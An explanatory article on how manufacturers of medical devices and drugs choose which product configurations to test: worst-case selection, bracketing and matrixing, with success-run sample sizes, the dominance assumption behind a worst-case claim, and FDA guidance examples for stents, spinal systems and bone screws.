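# Worst-case selection, bracketing and matrixing in verification testing

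## Why product families are not tested in full

In verification testing, a manufacturer checks that a design meets its written requirements. Most medical devices and medicines come in many versions, such as a catheter in dozens of sizes or a tablet in several strengths and packs. Manufacturers rarely test every version. They test some and argue that the results cover the rest. Worst-case selection, bracketing and matrixing are three established ways of choosing which versions to test, and each depends on an assumption about the untested versions. AI developers face a related problem when they test a model on prompts chosen for their difficulty and want to know how often it will fail in ordinary use.

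### What verification has to establish

FDA, the US regulator of drugs and devices, defined verification in its design control guidance as confirming with objective evidence that a product meets its specified requirements (FDA, 1997). Each requirement has to be precise enough to check. For a catheter, the thin tube that a doctor threads into a blood vessel, "must withstand repeated flexing" is too vague. In FDA's better version, the tester winds the catheter into a coil 50 mm across and straightens it fifty times, then checks for cracks or deformity.

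FDA distinguished verification from validation and production testing. Validation checks that the product serves its users. In a new building, verification would show that the air conditioning delivers the specified cooling to each room, and validation would show that the occupants are comfortable. Production testing screens finished units for manufacturing errors. A leak test on the production line can confirm that workers sealed an enclosure properly but miss a design fault, such as packaging material that lets gas diffuse through slowly. Verification tests the design, so its result applies to every unit built to that design, even though the tester handles only a few of them.

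Verification is also a legal duty. Congress extended FDA's authority to design controls in 1990, after findings that faulty design caused a significant proportion of recalls, according to the agency's 2026 inspection programme for device makers. The international quality standard ISO 13485 has had the force of law in the United States since February 2026, and it requires a verification plan with methods, sample sizes and acceptance criteria, according to RAPS's *Quality Management Systems for Drugs and Devices*. The manufacturer chooses the sample sizes and has to justify them. In *Statistical Techniques*, a talk for industry, FDA officer Glembin (2022) described an inspection finding against a firm that had measured viscosity on two groups of four units during design verification without documenting a statistical rationale for that plan.

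A product family is the set of versions that a single test programme has to cover, and each version is a configuration. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Design Verification Device Size and Sample Size Selection* (2015), which covers devices that work inside blood vessels, uses a balloon catheter as its running example. The catheter comes in any combination of five balloon diameters and five balloon lengths, so the family has 25 configurations. Diameter and length are the design factors, the variables that differ across the family and may affect the test result.

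The terms for test plans come from studies of how long drugs keep. FDA's *Q1D Bracketing and Matrixing Designs for Stability Testing of New Drug Substances* (2003) is the American text of an international guideline. A consolidated version has since replaced that guideline, according to EMA's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products*. FDA defines a full design as one that tests every combination of design factors at every time point. A reduced design leaves out some combinations or time points.

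### Fifty-nine units for one configuration

The number of units that a full test design requires depends first on how many each configuration needs. Suppose each unit either passes or fails its test, and let R, the reliability, be the fraction of all units of a given configuration that would pass. If the tester draws n units at random from a very large supply, each passes with probability R, and all n pass with probability Rⁿ.

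The manufacturer wants a test that a poor design would seldom get through. So it sets R to the lowest reliability it is willing to accept, and asks that a design at exactly that level pass with a probability of no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln R is negative, so that dividing by it turns the inequality round, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln R

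For 95% confidence in 95% reliability, the right-hand side is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, which rounds up to 59 units. A design that is only 95% reliable would pass a 58-unit test 5.1% of the time and a 59-unit test 4.8% of the time.

A success-run test passes only if all n units pass. The trade magazine Quality Digest describes the formula as one of the most common rationales for sample sizes with pass/fail data. The formula can also be used to calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with a test result at a given confidence level. After 59 passes and no failures, the bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 4.95%. The confidence level describes the test procedure, not the probability that a particular design has a failure rate below the bound. If many designs with a true failure rate of 5% went through the same test, fewer than one in twenty would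 pass.

The sample size is far more sensitive to the reliability than to the confidence:

| Confidence | Reliability | Units per configuration, no failures | Units for 72 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 | 1,584 |
| 95% | 90% | 29 | 2,088 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 4,248 |
| 95% | 99% | 299 | 21,528 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 2,995 | 215,640 |

ASTM recommends choosing the confidence and reliability levels based on the risk to the patient if the device fails the requirement. Its example is a balloon that must survive 20 inflations to its rated pressure, for which it uses 95% confidence and 90% reliability and therefore tests 29 units.

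A success-run test needs fewer units than a plan that allows failures, but it often rejects good designs. A design with a true reliability of 99% has only a 55% chance of passing a 59-unit test with no failures. A plan for the same 95/95 claim that allows one failure needs 93 units and gives that design a 76% chance of passing.

Measuring each unit's performance, where possible, can greatly reduce the number of units needed. ASTM's burst-pressure example requires 95% confidence in 99.9% reliability, which would take 2,995 units with pass/fail testing, but it uses only 20. The tester inflates each balloon until it bursts, records the pressure, and checks that the average minus 4.318 standard deviations is at or above the rated pressure. The smaller sample depends on the assumption that burst pressures follow a normal distribution far into the tail, where 20 balloons provide no data. ASTM warns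 that a design that should fail can pass if the real tail is heavier than the normal one on the side of the limit.

### The bill for a whole family

A hypothetical family of balloon catheters with 6 diameters (3 to 8 mm) and 12 balloon lengths (20 to 240 mm in steps of 20) has 72 configurations. Testing 59 units of each would take 4,248 catheters.

Those 4,248 catheters cover one requirement. MedTech Dive, summarising FDA's draft recommendations for balloon catheters used in peripheral arteries, listed thirteen kinds of bench test, including burst pressure, fatigue, deflation time, bond strength, kinking and particle shedding. Some of these destroy the specimen, so no two of them can use the same unit. *Determining Reliability Requirements and Testing Costs in the Early Stages* (Eubanks, 2010) illustrates the conflict between sample size and budget with a home-use injector that has to be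 95% reliable. The engineer asks how many units are needed to verify that figure, while the project manager, who has a tight budget, asks what the testing will cost and adds that marketing will not accept a single failure.

Besides being expensive, testing every configuration can fail a sound product family. If the manufacturer runs 72 success-run tests and requires the family to pass every one, all 4,248 catheters have to pass. Even if every configuration had a true reliability of 99.9%, well above the required 95%, the chance of that would be 0.999 to the power 4,248, or about 1.4%, so the manufacturer would almost certainly see at least one failure. Plans that allow a failure or two need still more units. Using measured data instead of pass/fail results would reduce the number where the requirement permits it, but 20 units for each of 72 configurations is still 1,440 catheters for one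 test.

If the catheters have a three-year shelf life and the manufacturer tests them when new and after 12, 24 and 36 months, the full design grows again, to 16,992 units. For medicines, the duration of testing is also a burden. Munden (2005) noted in *The role of bracketing and matrixing in efficient design of stability protocols* that a new product licence generally requires twelve months of stability data, which often puts this testing on the critical path of development.

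### From units to a configuration, and from configurations to a family

A manufacturer that tests 59 catheters of one size and then declares the family verified is making one inference from the sample to all catheters of that size, and another from that size to the rest of the family. The two inferences have different justifications.

One inference is from the 59 catheters to all other catheters of the same size. Random sampling supports it, and the success-run formula gives the strength of that support. Glembin called representative samples "critical to making valid inference about the population". In 1997, FDA warned that some manufacturers let their best assembly workers build the test articles, which can hide problems in the manufacturing process. Fifty-nine catheters built that way would represent only the best workers' output. ASTM's guide leaves variation between production lots to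 the validation of the manufacturing process, so a sample from a single lot supports a narrower claim than the formula alone suggests.

The other inference is from the tested size to the 71 untested sizes. The formula does not support this inference because it contains only n, C and R, not diameter or length. If the manufacturer tests 5,900 catheters of 5 mm by 100 mm instead of 59, all without failure, the upper confidence bound on that size's failure rate falls from 4.95% to about 0.05%. The results still place no statistical limit on the failure rate of the 8 mm by 240 mm catheter.

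Knowledge of how the product works can justify applying one size's test results to the other. ASTM gives the simple example of the threaded connector at the outer end of the catheter. If the connector's thread dimensions, material and requirement are the same throughout the family, any size can represent all of them in a test of the connector. A reviewer would challenge this argument on engineering grounds, for instance by asking whether the connector really is the same part on every size. The guide covers which sizes to test in one section and how many units of each in the next, and it calls for a justification whenever the manufacturer leaves sizes out.

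Drawing the 59 units at random from the whole family, in proportion to sales, avoids the engineering argument and is a valid way to bound the average failure rate of the catheters sold. But if one of the 72 sizes always fails, the others never do, and all sell equally well, the family's overall reliability is 98.6%. A claim of 95% is then true, and a random sample of 59 has a 44% chance of containing no catheter of the bad size, yet every patient who needs that size gets a device that fails. A manufacturer that has to show that each configuration meets the requirement therefore cannot rely on the average.

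### Three ways to test less

Worst-case selection means testing only the configuration that the manufacturer expects to be most likely to fail. If all sizes share one shaft design, the worst case for balloon deflation time is the 8 mm by 240 mm catheter, because a larger balloon holds more fluid, which has to leave through the same channel. The manufacturer then tests 59 units instead of 4,248. This approach relies on the dominance assumption, that no untested configuration fails more often than the tested one. Choosing the worst-case configuration is a separate decision from raising the load or temperature of the test, since a manufacturer can inflate any of the 72 sizes beyond its rated pressure or store it in a hot chamber.

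Bracketing means testing only the extremes of a design factor and taking them to represent everything between. With two factors, the extremes are the four corners of the family: 3 mm by 20 mm, 3 mm by 240 mm, 8 mm by 20 mm and 8 mm by 240 mm. At 59 units each, that is 236 catheters. ASTM suggests a four-corner test of this kind for families with no known worst case, but the manufacturer must still believe that no size in between performs worse than the corners.

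Matrixing means testing a different planned subset of combinations at each time point. (It is unrelated to "device matrix", ASTM's term for a product family.) In the three-year study of the catheters, the manufacturer could test all 72 sizes when new and again at 36 months, with one half tested at 12 months and the other half at 24. Each size would then be tested at three time points instead of four, reducing the total from 16,992 units to 12,744. This follows the pattern FDA set out for medicines, with complete testing at the start and end and gaps only in between. The reduction is much smaller than with the other two methods, but this plan produces data on every size. It assumes that the sizes tested at a given time point represent those left out.

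## What a passed worst-case test proves about the family

Let p(x) be the failure probability of configuration x, the fraction of all its units that would fail the test, and let w be the configuration that the manufacturer tests. The dominance assumption is then a list of inequalities:

p(x) ≤ p(w) for every x in the family

Suppose 59 units of w pass, which puts the upper confidence bound U on p(w) at 4.95% with 95% confidence. If the inequalities hold and p(w) is no higher than U, then no p(x) is higher than U either. The same goes for the average failure rate that users experience. Let u(x) be the share of use that falls on configuration x, with all the shares adding up to one. Then

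Σ u(x) p(x) ≤ Σ u(x) p(w) = p(w) ≤ U

The bound does not depend on the usage distribution, so the manufacturer does not need to know how sales divide among the sizes, and the bound still holds if the mix changes. The manufacturer also does not need to correct for the number of claims, because every claim depends on the single event that p(w) lies below U. If it had computed 72 bounds from 72 separate tests, it would have to allow for 72 chances of error.

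The bound may be very loose. If w fails 4% of the time and every other size fails 0.1% of the time, the family's overall failure rate is far below 4.95%, but the test of w doesn't show this. A failed test is also hard to interpret, because it is evidence against w but doesn't show whether the other sizes are sound.

### What the 95% covers

*Statistical Intervals* (Meeker, Hahn and Escobar, 2017), a standard handbook, presents confidence bounds as tools for quantifying sampling uncertainty. They don't account for uncertainty about whether w is the worst configuration. The passed test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that no configuration fails more than 4.95% of the time, provided that none fails more often than w.

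A rough calculation shows how much the condition can matter. Suppose a manufacturer picks the wrong configuration in a fraction d of its families. Take the families that contain a member failing more than 5% of the time, which the test ought to stop. With the right pick, such a family passes less than 5% of the time. With a wrong pick it could pass every time, if the configuration chosen never fails. The overall chance of passing can therefore be as high as

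0.05 × (1 − d) + d

which is 14.5% when d is one in ten. Testing more units of w shrinks the first term and leaves the second where it was. Few manufacturers could put a number on d, since they would need to have tested whole families often enough to learn how frequently their engineers picked wrongly.

### Twelve configurations, one of them bad

In a hypothetical family of 12 configurations that sell in equal numbers, eleven fail 1% of the time and one fails 20% of the time. The manufacturer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

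| Plan | Chance that this family passes | What a pass bounds at 4.95% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 units of the 20% configuration | 2 in a million | Every configuration and the average, given dominance |
| 59 units of a 1% configuration, chosen by mistake | 55% | Only the configuration tested |
| 59 units drawn at random across the family | 21% | Only the average |
| 59 units of each configuration (708 in all) | 3 in a billion | Every configuration and the average |

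If the manufacturer tests the true worst case, the chance of a pass is 0.8 to the power 59, so the test will almost certainly expose the problem. If it tests the wrong member of the family, the chance is 0.99 to the power 59, or about 55%, and a pass will lead it to declare the family sound. The certificate would show the same calculation whichever member had passed.

Passing a test of the wrong configuration does not limit the family's average failure rate either. In this family the average is 2.6%, so a claim that it lies below 5% would be true, but only by luck. If half of all sales were of the bad configuration, the average would be 10.5%, and the family would still pass 55% of the time because the test does not depend on the sales mix. Testing more units of the wrong configuration does not help much. With 299 units the chance of a pass falls to 5%, but only because the tested configuration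 itself has a 1% failure rate. If the eleven good configurations never failed, the family would pass however many units the manufacturer tested.

In the random sample, by contrast, each unit fails with the average probability of 2.6%, so all 59 pass 21% of the time. A pass would be correct, because the average is below 4.95%. An average below U also weakly limits the failure probability of a single configuration. Since u(x)p(x) cannot exceed the average, p(x) ≤ U / u(x). This limit is 59% for one of twelve configurations with equal sales, but for one of the 72 catheter sizes it is above 100% and therefore gives no information.

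### Can judgement support a confidence level?

In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, Deming (1975) distinguished enumerative studies, which count how many units in a defined population belong to some class, from analytic studies, which guide changes to a process and so concern its future output. He held that in an enumerative study, a sample chosen by judgement is worth no more than the reputation of the person who signs the report, because only that person's judgement limits the error. For analytic studies, he recommended choosing the test conditions deliberately. An investigator comparing two treatments may wisely begin with widely different climates, or with the extremes of a disease's severity. A random sample of all the world's arable land would spread the trial too thinly to show where one treatment beats the other.

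Worst-case selection uses a deliberately chosen configuration to support a claim about frequency, a use that Deming distrusted. One defence is that the manufacturer treats the failure rate of w only as a ceiling for the family, not as an estimate. The ceiling holds if the inequalities hold, but those rest on engineering judgement, so the objection still applies. Deming also maintained that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic problem, because conditions may change after the study. On that view, testing 59 units of w does not give a full guarantee even for next year's units of w.

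US agencies argued publicly over the same inference after the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. The Postal Service, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Environmental Protection Agency looked for spores in 286 postal facilities, mostly by sampling where they judged contamination most likely, such as on mail-sorting machines. *Anthrax Detection* (2005), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, quotes CDC's defence that if the agent does not turn up in a high-probability area, a low-probability area is unlikely to test positive. CDC described this as a worst-case approach and traced it to occupational health, where investigators start with the most exposed workers. But it conceded that "targeted sampling does not support statistical inferences".

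GAO found CDC's reasoning plausible on its face but noted that it depends on identifying the source correctly and using methods sensitive enough to detect the spores. Of the 23 facilities that eventually tested positive, two had first tested negative, and one of these, in Wallingford, Connecticut, tested positive only in the fourth round. The choice of sampling locations may not fully explain the early negatives, because the Postal Service generally used dry swabs, the least effective collection method. GAO wanted a random sampling plan for each building, with the spots most likely to be contaminated sampled first for speed and the rest of the plan completed if those tested negative. EPA similarly advises in its sampling guidance that judgement can make either a random or a judgemental plan more efficient, but that confidence in the results of a purely judgemental plan cannot be accurately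 quantified.

The anthrax case also shows that "worst case" is ambiguous. CDC ranked places by how likely they were to be contaminated. Such a ranking can be reasonable even if the most suspect place is clean and a less suspect one is contaminated. Dominance is a claim about the actual order of the failure rates. An engineer who considers the longest catheter the most likely to be the worst has not yet claimed that it is the worst, as the inequalities require.

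### A model that gives judgement a number

CDC's institute for occupational safety later funded an attempt to give targeted samples a formal weight. *An Environmental Sampling Model for Combining Judgment and Randomly Placed Samples* (Sego, Anderson and colleagues, 2007) describes a Bayesian model, built at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), that updates a prior belief about contamination with the sample results. The model assumes that each high-risk spot is contaminated with probability θ and each remaining spot with probability θ/r, where r is how many times likelier the high-risk spots are to be contaminated. Because both probabilities depend on θ, clean results at the high-risk spots lower the estimated probability of contamination in the rest of the room.

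The example is a room 8 feet long, wide and high, divided into 3,568 squares. The investigators sample all 25 high-risk squares, and the prior probability that all 25 are clean is 70%. The table gives how many additional random samples, all clean, would bring the probability of the stated conclusion to 95%.

| Assumed r | To conclude that 99% of squares are clean | To conclude that every square is clean |
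|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 3,362 |
| 3 | 50 | 3,354 |
| 5 | 0 | 3,346 |

For the 99% conclusion, raising r from 1 to 5 reduces the number of measurements by 205, but the value of r is an opinion, and if it is wrong, the calculated confidence is wrong too. Suppose the investigators assume that r is 3 and take 50 random samples, but the suspect squares are in fact no more likely than the others to be contaminated. Putting r = 1 into the model's formula gives a probability of about 74% instead of 95%. Sego and colleagues therefore advised choosing a low r and, without evidence to the contrary, never going above 5. PNNL repeats the advice in the guidance for its sampling software and recommends a range of 1.5 to 5. Under that guidance, users also have to accept the assumption that clean results from the high-risk spots raise confidence in the others.

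The assumed r hardly affects the conclusion about every square. The model treats high-risk squares as worse only on average, so it allows exceptions, and ruling out even one means checking almost every square. A manufacturer that has to vouch for each size must likewise test almost all of them unless it can defend the strict ordering, p(x) ≤ p(w) for every x. *Acceptance sampling using judgmental and randomly selected samples* (Sego, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) extended the approach from rooms to any population of items with a high-risk and a low-risk group, so it could in principle apply to a product family.

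There are few proofs of the inference itself. In *Statistics for Testing Under Adverse Conditions*, Pease, Anderson and colleagues (2019) wrote that testing under adverse conditions is very common in industry and large government projects, but that its statistical basis "remains poorly explored". They proved a version for test conditions. Under certain assumptions, if the inputs are normally distributed and the tester sets each to at least its 95th percentile, the outcome is also at its 95th percentile. This supports a claim about most conditions, whereas dominance would cover all of them. Trade writers are more confident, and Electronics Cooling (2025) describes a statistical method for justifying fewer samples by testing them more severely. But in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned that extrapolating from harsh test conditions to normal use raises serious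 concerns, even with a physically based model.

### Splitting the units over several candidates

A manufacturer that cannot identify the worst configuration may be able to narrow it to a few. For the balloon catheters, those might be the four corners of the family. The manufacturer then has to assume only that no size is worse than the worst corner, which is a weaker and more credible assumption.

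Dividing a sample of about 60 among four corners leaves 15 units per corner, and 15 passes without a failure give an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or 18%, on a corner's failure rate. The bound holds for all four corners at once, because if any of them failed more than 18% of the time, the chance of 15 passes there would be under 5%. Pooling the 60 results gives a bound of 4.9%, but only on the average failure rate of the four corners, which can hide a bad corner just as the average of a whole family can.

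A 95/95 claim for each of the four corners still takes 236 units. In general, when any of k candidates could be the worst, making the same claim for each takes k times the sample. Splitting 60 units evenly across the four corners can still catch gross faults. If one corner fails 20% of the time and the other three fail 1% of the time, all 60 units pass only about 2% of the time. If the bad corner fails 10% of the time, they all pass 13% of the time.

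### Allowing for a worst case that is not quite the worst

Another way to weaken the assumption is to admit a margin. Suppose the manufacturer will assert only that no configuration fails more than twice as often as w:

p(x) ≤ 2 p(w) for every x

To show that every p(x) is below 5%, the test now has to show that p(w) is below 2.5%. That takes 119 units instead of 59, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.975) is 118.3. The same calculation applies to other margins.

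| An untested configuration may fail up to | Units of w for a 95/95 claim |
|---|---|
| As often as w | 59 |
| 1.5 times as often | 89 |
| Twice as often | 119 |
| 3 times as often | 179 |
| 5 times as often | 299 |
| 12 times as often | 718 |

The sample size grows roughly in proportion to the margin. Testing every configuration in the family of 12 takes 708 units and needs no dominance assumption, so a manufacturer that wants a margin of 12 would do better to test them all. Margins require fewer units than full testing when the family is large and there is little doubt about dominance.

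Larger samples do little to protect against a serious misjudgement. The mistaken pick in the earlier example was wrong by a factor of 20, and after doubling the sample to 119 units the manufacturer would still pass that family 30% of the time. Doubling the sample also makes good designs more likely to fail the test. If every member of a family fails only 1% of the time, the family's chance of passing drops from 55% to 30%.

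If the claim concerns only the average, the manufacturer can instead allow for exceptions. Suppose dominance holds for all but a share e of use, and nothing is known about the rest. The average is then at most (1 − e)U + e. With 59 passes and e at 2%, the bound rises from 4.95% to 6.9%. Testing more units of w cannot bring the bound below 2%, because it provides no information about the exceptions.

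### Checking the order with a few extra units

The assumption concerns configurations that the manufacturer does not test, so the direct way to check it is to run limited tests on some of them. Intermediate configurations deserve particular attention when the test plan covers only the extremes. As a medical example of such a gap, Deming cited a report that drug-testing routines left out the middle of pregnancy, although it might be as vulnerable to harm as the early part.

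The table gives the chance that such a check will find at least one failure, which depends on the number of units and on how bad the overlooked configuration is.

| Units of the checked configuration | It fails 5% of the time | It fails 10% | It fails 20% | It fails 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 49% | 88% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 54% | 79% | 96% | over 99.9% |

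Testing three or five units will usually reveal a configuration that fails half the time but miss one that fails 5% or 10% of the time. Five clean results at an intermediate size only put an upper bound of 45% on its failure rate. A report that "confirmatory testing at intermediate sizes found no failures" is weak support for dominance unless it also gives the sample sizes.

The manufacturer also has to decide how to divide its test units among configurations. Suppose it has 15 units for the eleven configurations it did not test, one of which fails 20% of the time, and it does not know which one. Testing five units of each of three randomly chosen configurations finds the bad one 18% of the time. Spreading the 15 units over all eleven finds it 26% of the time. Concentrating the units makes sense only when there is a reason to suspect particular configurations.

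It helps to write down in advance what a failure will mean, because it is easy to explain one away afterwards. If the manufacturer tests five units of each of the eleven members, and every member has an acceptable failure rate of 1%, there is still a 42% chance of at least one failure. One failure in five units, compared with none in 59 units of w, suggests but does not prove that the ranking is wrong.

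Proving the order with pass/fail results is seldom practical. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a configuration that fails 2% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the manufacturer would need about 1,800 units of each. If the test produces a measurement, such as burst pressure, and the measurements follow normal distributions with the same spread, about 170 of each would be enough.

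Measurements are even more valuable when nothing fails. Suppose the average burst pressure is four standard deviations above the limit for w and only three for an intermediate size. Fifty-nine units of either would very probably all pass, so the pass/fail results would not reveal that the ranking was wrong. Measuring about 14 units of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the error.

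## Choosing and defending the worst-case device

A manufacturer using worst-case selection has to decide which configuration is the worst case before testing the family. Engineers usually list the design factors, identify the failure mode each test is meant to detect, work out which factor levels drive that failure, rank the configurations, and record their reasons. They have to do this separately for each test, because a size that does worst in one test may do well in another.

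### Finding the worst size of a stent

A stent is a small metal tube that a doctor expands inside a narrowed artery to hold it open. FDA's *Non-Clinical Engineering Tests and Recommended Labeling for Intravascular Stents* (2010) uses the example of a coronary stent in four diameters, from 2.5 to 4.0 mm, and four lengths, from 8 to 24 mm. To follow the steps on this family of 16 sizes, suppose that a balloon expands the stent and that it consists of zigzag rings joined end to end. Each ring has six zigzags in the 2.5 and 3.0 mm sizes and nine in the 3.5 and 4.0 mm sizes, and all the struts have the same length and thickness. (These details are invented.)

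The list of design factors starts with those on the label, here diameter and length. It also includes tolerances and the number of zigzags, which varies across the family but appears only in the engineering drawings. FDA recommends testing extreme tolerances as well as extreme sizes, and a strut cut at the thin end of its tolerance is weaker than one of nominal thickness.

For each test, the engineer then names the physical event that would count as failure. In a radial strength test, the stent deforms permanently under outside pressure. In a delivery test, the stent sticks or is damaged in a sharp bend of a model artery. In a fatigue test, a strut cracks after years of pulsing with the artery. FDA recommends durability testing to the equivalent of ten years, which is about 380 million heartbeats at 72 a minute.

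After naming the event, the engineer can look for its causes. Squeezing a ring of diameter D with pressure P puts a load on its wall proportional to P × D. At the same pressure, the wall of the 4.0 mm stent carries 60% more load than that of the 2.5 mm stent, so the widest stents are likely to collapse first. In the delivery test, the widest and longest stent has the most metal and balloon to push around the bend.

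Fatigue depends on how far the zigzags flex. Let α be the angle between a strut and the stent's long axis, and s the length of the strut. Each strut then spans s sin α of the ring's circumference. If a heartbeat stretches the circumference by a small fraction ε, the angle has to open by an amount δ, where

s cos α · δ = ε s sin α, so δ = ε tan α

The zigzags that are already open widest therefore flex the most. One zigzag spans 1.31 mm of the circumference in the 2.5 mm stent, 1.57 mm in the 3.0 mm stent, 1.22 mm in the 3.5 mm stent and 1.40 mm in the 4.0 mm stent. By this model, the worst diameter for fatigue is 3.0 mm, an intermediate size. With struts 1.2 mm long, the 3.0 mm stent flexes 21% more than the 4.0 mm stent.

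The model leaves out the links between rings and the curve of the artery, so an engineer would check the ranking with finite element analysis, which divides the part into small pieces and calculates the stress in each. FDA recommends validating the finite element model on the bench, for instance by squeezing real stents and comparing the measured forces and displacements with the calculated ones. If two sizes are still close after calculation and simulation, engineers can compare them in a pilot test, preferably with measurements instead of pass/fail results.

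The last step is to write the rationale. A useful one names the failure mode, gives the calculated flexing for all four diameters, reports how well the simulation matched the bench tests, and identifies the second-worst size. If the two worst sizes are close, testing both is usually less work than defending the choice between them. A rationale that says only "We tested the 4.0 mm by 24 mm stent because it is the largest" gives a reviewer little to check, and it would be wrong for the fatigue test. The rationale can also record which design changes would mean reconsidering the choice. For example, if the manufacturer later added a 3.25 mm stent with six zigzags per ring, the new size would lie between two existing ones but be worse for fatigue than either.

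General experience is a poor substitute for this reasoning. FDA lets manufacturers cite earlier tests of stents from the same device family if they explain why the tests are relevant, but a statement such as "alloy X has been used in stents" is generally not enough.

### Different tests, different sizes

In the invented stent family, four tests lead to four different choices:

| Test | What makes a size worse | Likely worst size |
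|---|---|---|
| Radial strength | The load on the wall grows with diameter, and end rings, with a neighbour on one side only, make up more of a short stent | 4.0 mm by 8 mm |
| Delivery force | More metal and balloon to push around a bend | 4.0 mm by 24 mm |
| Fatigue | The widest-open zigzags flex most | 3.0 mm, with the length to be settled by simulation |
| Visibility on X-ray | Less metal to see | 2.5 mm by 8 mm |

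A four-corner plan would include three of these sizes and miss the one for fatigue. Four corners is still FDA's default for stents, but the agency departs from it when the physics of a test justifies a different selection. For burst pressure, it recommends testing the longest balloon of every diameter plus the shortest balloon of the smallest and largest diameters, or six of the 16 sizes. For deflation time, it names the largest diameter at the longest length and leaves the manufacturer to evaluate which others to test. For radial strength, it recommends testing every labelled diameter. For coating damage and particle shedding, it adds an intermediate size to the four corners. For fatigue, it names no size and asks the manufacturer to choose based on the stress analysis.

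Chemical tests add other criteria. FDA's *Select Updates for Non-Clinical Engineering Tests and Recommended Labeling for Intravascular Stents* (2015) suggests the largest surface area as the worst case for nickel leaching from the metal. For pitting corrosion, it tells manufacturers to consider geometry as well as surface area and size, because tightly curved regions are hard to polish. The worst case for corrosion may therefore be the stent that is hardest to polish.

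Every stent test report should state how many specimens the manufacturer tested and in which sizes, with a rationale for both. The 2010 guidance also warns that the worst combination of device and body "occasionally" lies in the middle of the range, and advises manufacturers to check for this when they write the test protocol. These are recommendations, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

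The anatomy in that combination also needs a worst case, and here the agency accepts less than the maximum. For most coronary stents, it recommends testing in a mock artery bent to a radius of 15 mm, which it describes as the worst case for 90% of the population. Up to one patient in ten may have a sharper bend, so passing at 15 mm supports a claim about most arteries, even if the manufacturer has chosen the stent size correctly.

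### Spinal systems, plates and screws

Surgeons assemble spinal systems from rods or plates, screws, hooks and connectors to hold vertebrae still while they fuse. There are far more possible assemblies than parts. FDA's *Spinal System 510(k)s* (2004) recommends that manufacturers test the assembly most likely to loosen or fail and explain how they identified it. (A 510(k) is an application to market a device on the grounds that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate.) According to the guidance, the worst assembly depends on the device design and the test. For screw-and-rod systems, it suggests the thinnest rod with the thinnest screws. For implants that replace a vertebra, it suggests testing the tallest component with the smallest cross-section in bending and torsion. In pure compression, only the cross-section matters.

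Whether to include a part can also depend on the test. The guidance includes cross-connectors, which tie the two rods together, in compression bending tests but excludes them from static torsion tests, where they would presumably stiffen the assembly and improve the result.

FDA's *Spinal Plating Systems* (2020) sets up a shorter route to market in which a plate has to meet fixed performance criteria instead of matching a predicate. The criteria come from standard test assemblies, such as a neck plate spanning two levels of the spine. A manufacturer can use the route only if the standard assembly represents the worst case for its device.

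These guidances recommend small samples, with at least six specimens of the worst-case assembly in the 2004 guidance and at least five for the static tests in the 2020 guidance. Even if all six passed, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate would be 39%, so counting passes cannot support a claim like 95/95. The tests instead compare measured strength with a predicate or a fixed criterion, and rely mainly on a comfortable margin for the weakest assembly. For the static tests, the 2020 criteria even allow individual specimens to fall short, as long as the average meets the criterion and the standard deviation is no more than 10% of the average.

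FDA's *Orthopedic Non-Spinal Bone Plates, Screws, and Washers* (2024) lists the factors that should guide the choice of worst-case device. For a plate, they include thickness, length, overall shape and second moment of area, which measures how well a cross-section resists bending. For a screw, they include inner and outer diameters, thread pitch and thread length. A system that covers many designs or several parts of the body may have more than one worst case. The guidance gives five units as the historically accepted minimum sample size. It also allows computer models or engineering calculations to replace some or all of the mechanical tests if the manufacturer can support them.

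One such calculation predicts the force needed to pull a screw straight out of bone:

F = S × L × π × D × (0.5 + 0.57735 d/p)

Here S is the shear strength of the bone or test foam, L the length of the thread, D the outer diameter, d the depth of the thread and p its pitch. The guidance gives 3.395 MPa as a value of S for a standard test foam. Take two invented screws of the same metal, and compare their pullout force with their strength against twisting, which grows roughly with the cube of the core diameter:

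| Screw | Core diameter | Pitch | Thread length | Predicted pullout force | Relative twisting strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 mm | 2.4 mm | 1.25 mm | 10 mm | 281 N | 100% |
| 2.7 mm | 1.9 mm | 1.0 mm | 16 mm | 337 N | 50% |

The thicker screw is the worst case for pullout because its thread is short, and the thinner screw is the worst case for twisting off during insertion. Choosing the smallest screw for both tests would therefore be correct for only one of them. The formula assumes that the thread engages the bone almost ideally, and FDA cautions that it may not apply where the surgical technique does not achieve that engagement.

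The same guidance applies worst-case reasoning to later products. Adding a plate thinner or thicker than the predicate may require a new submission, because a thin plate can break and a thick one can protrude under the skin and cause pain. Adding an intermediate size with the same design, material and processing generally does not, because it would not usually create a new worst case. This reasoning is sound where strength changes steadily with size. It would not hold for the 3.25 mm stent described earlier, even though the catalogue would list it as an intermediate size.

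### What 65 simulation reports left out

Manufacturers often use simulation to rank sizes. *Assessing the use of finite element analysis for mechanical performance evaluation* (Baumann, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 510(k) submissions for intervertebral fusion devices, the cages that surgeons place between two vertebrae, that FDA cleared between 2013 and 2017. Of these submissions, 65 contained a finite element report, and in all 65 the manufacturer had used the simulation to pick the worst-case size or shape for bench testing.

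The reviewers checked each report for the elements that FDA's guidance on computer modelling recommends. They recorded only whether an element was present, without judging its quality.

| Element of the report | Share of the 65 submissions |
|---|---|
| Shape of the device | 97% |
| Loads and supports | 95% |
| Material properties | 77% |
| Information on the mesh of small pieces | 60% |
| Validation against a test or other comparison | 34% |
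| Check that a finer mesh gives the same answer | 14% |
| Check that the software solves its equations correctly | 5% |

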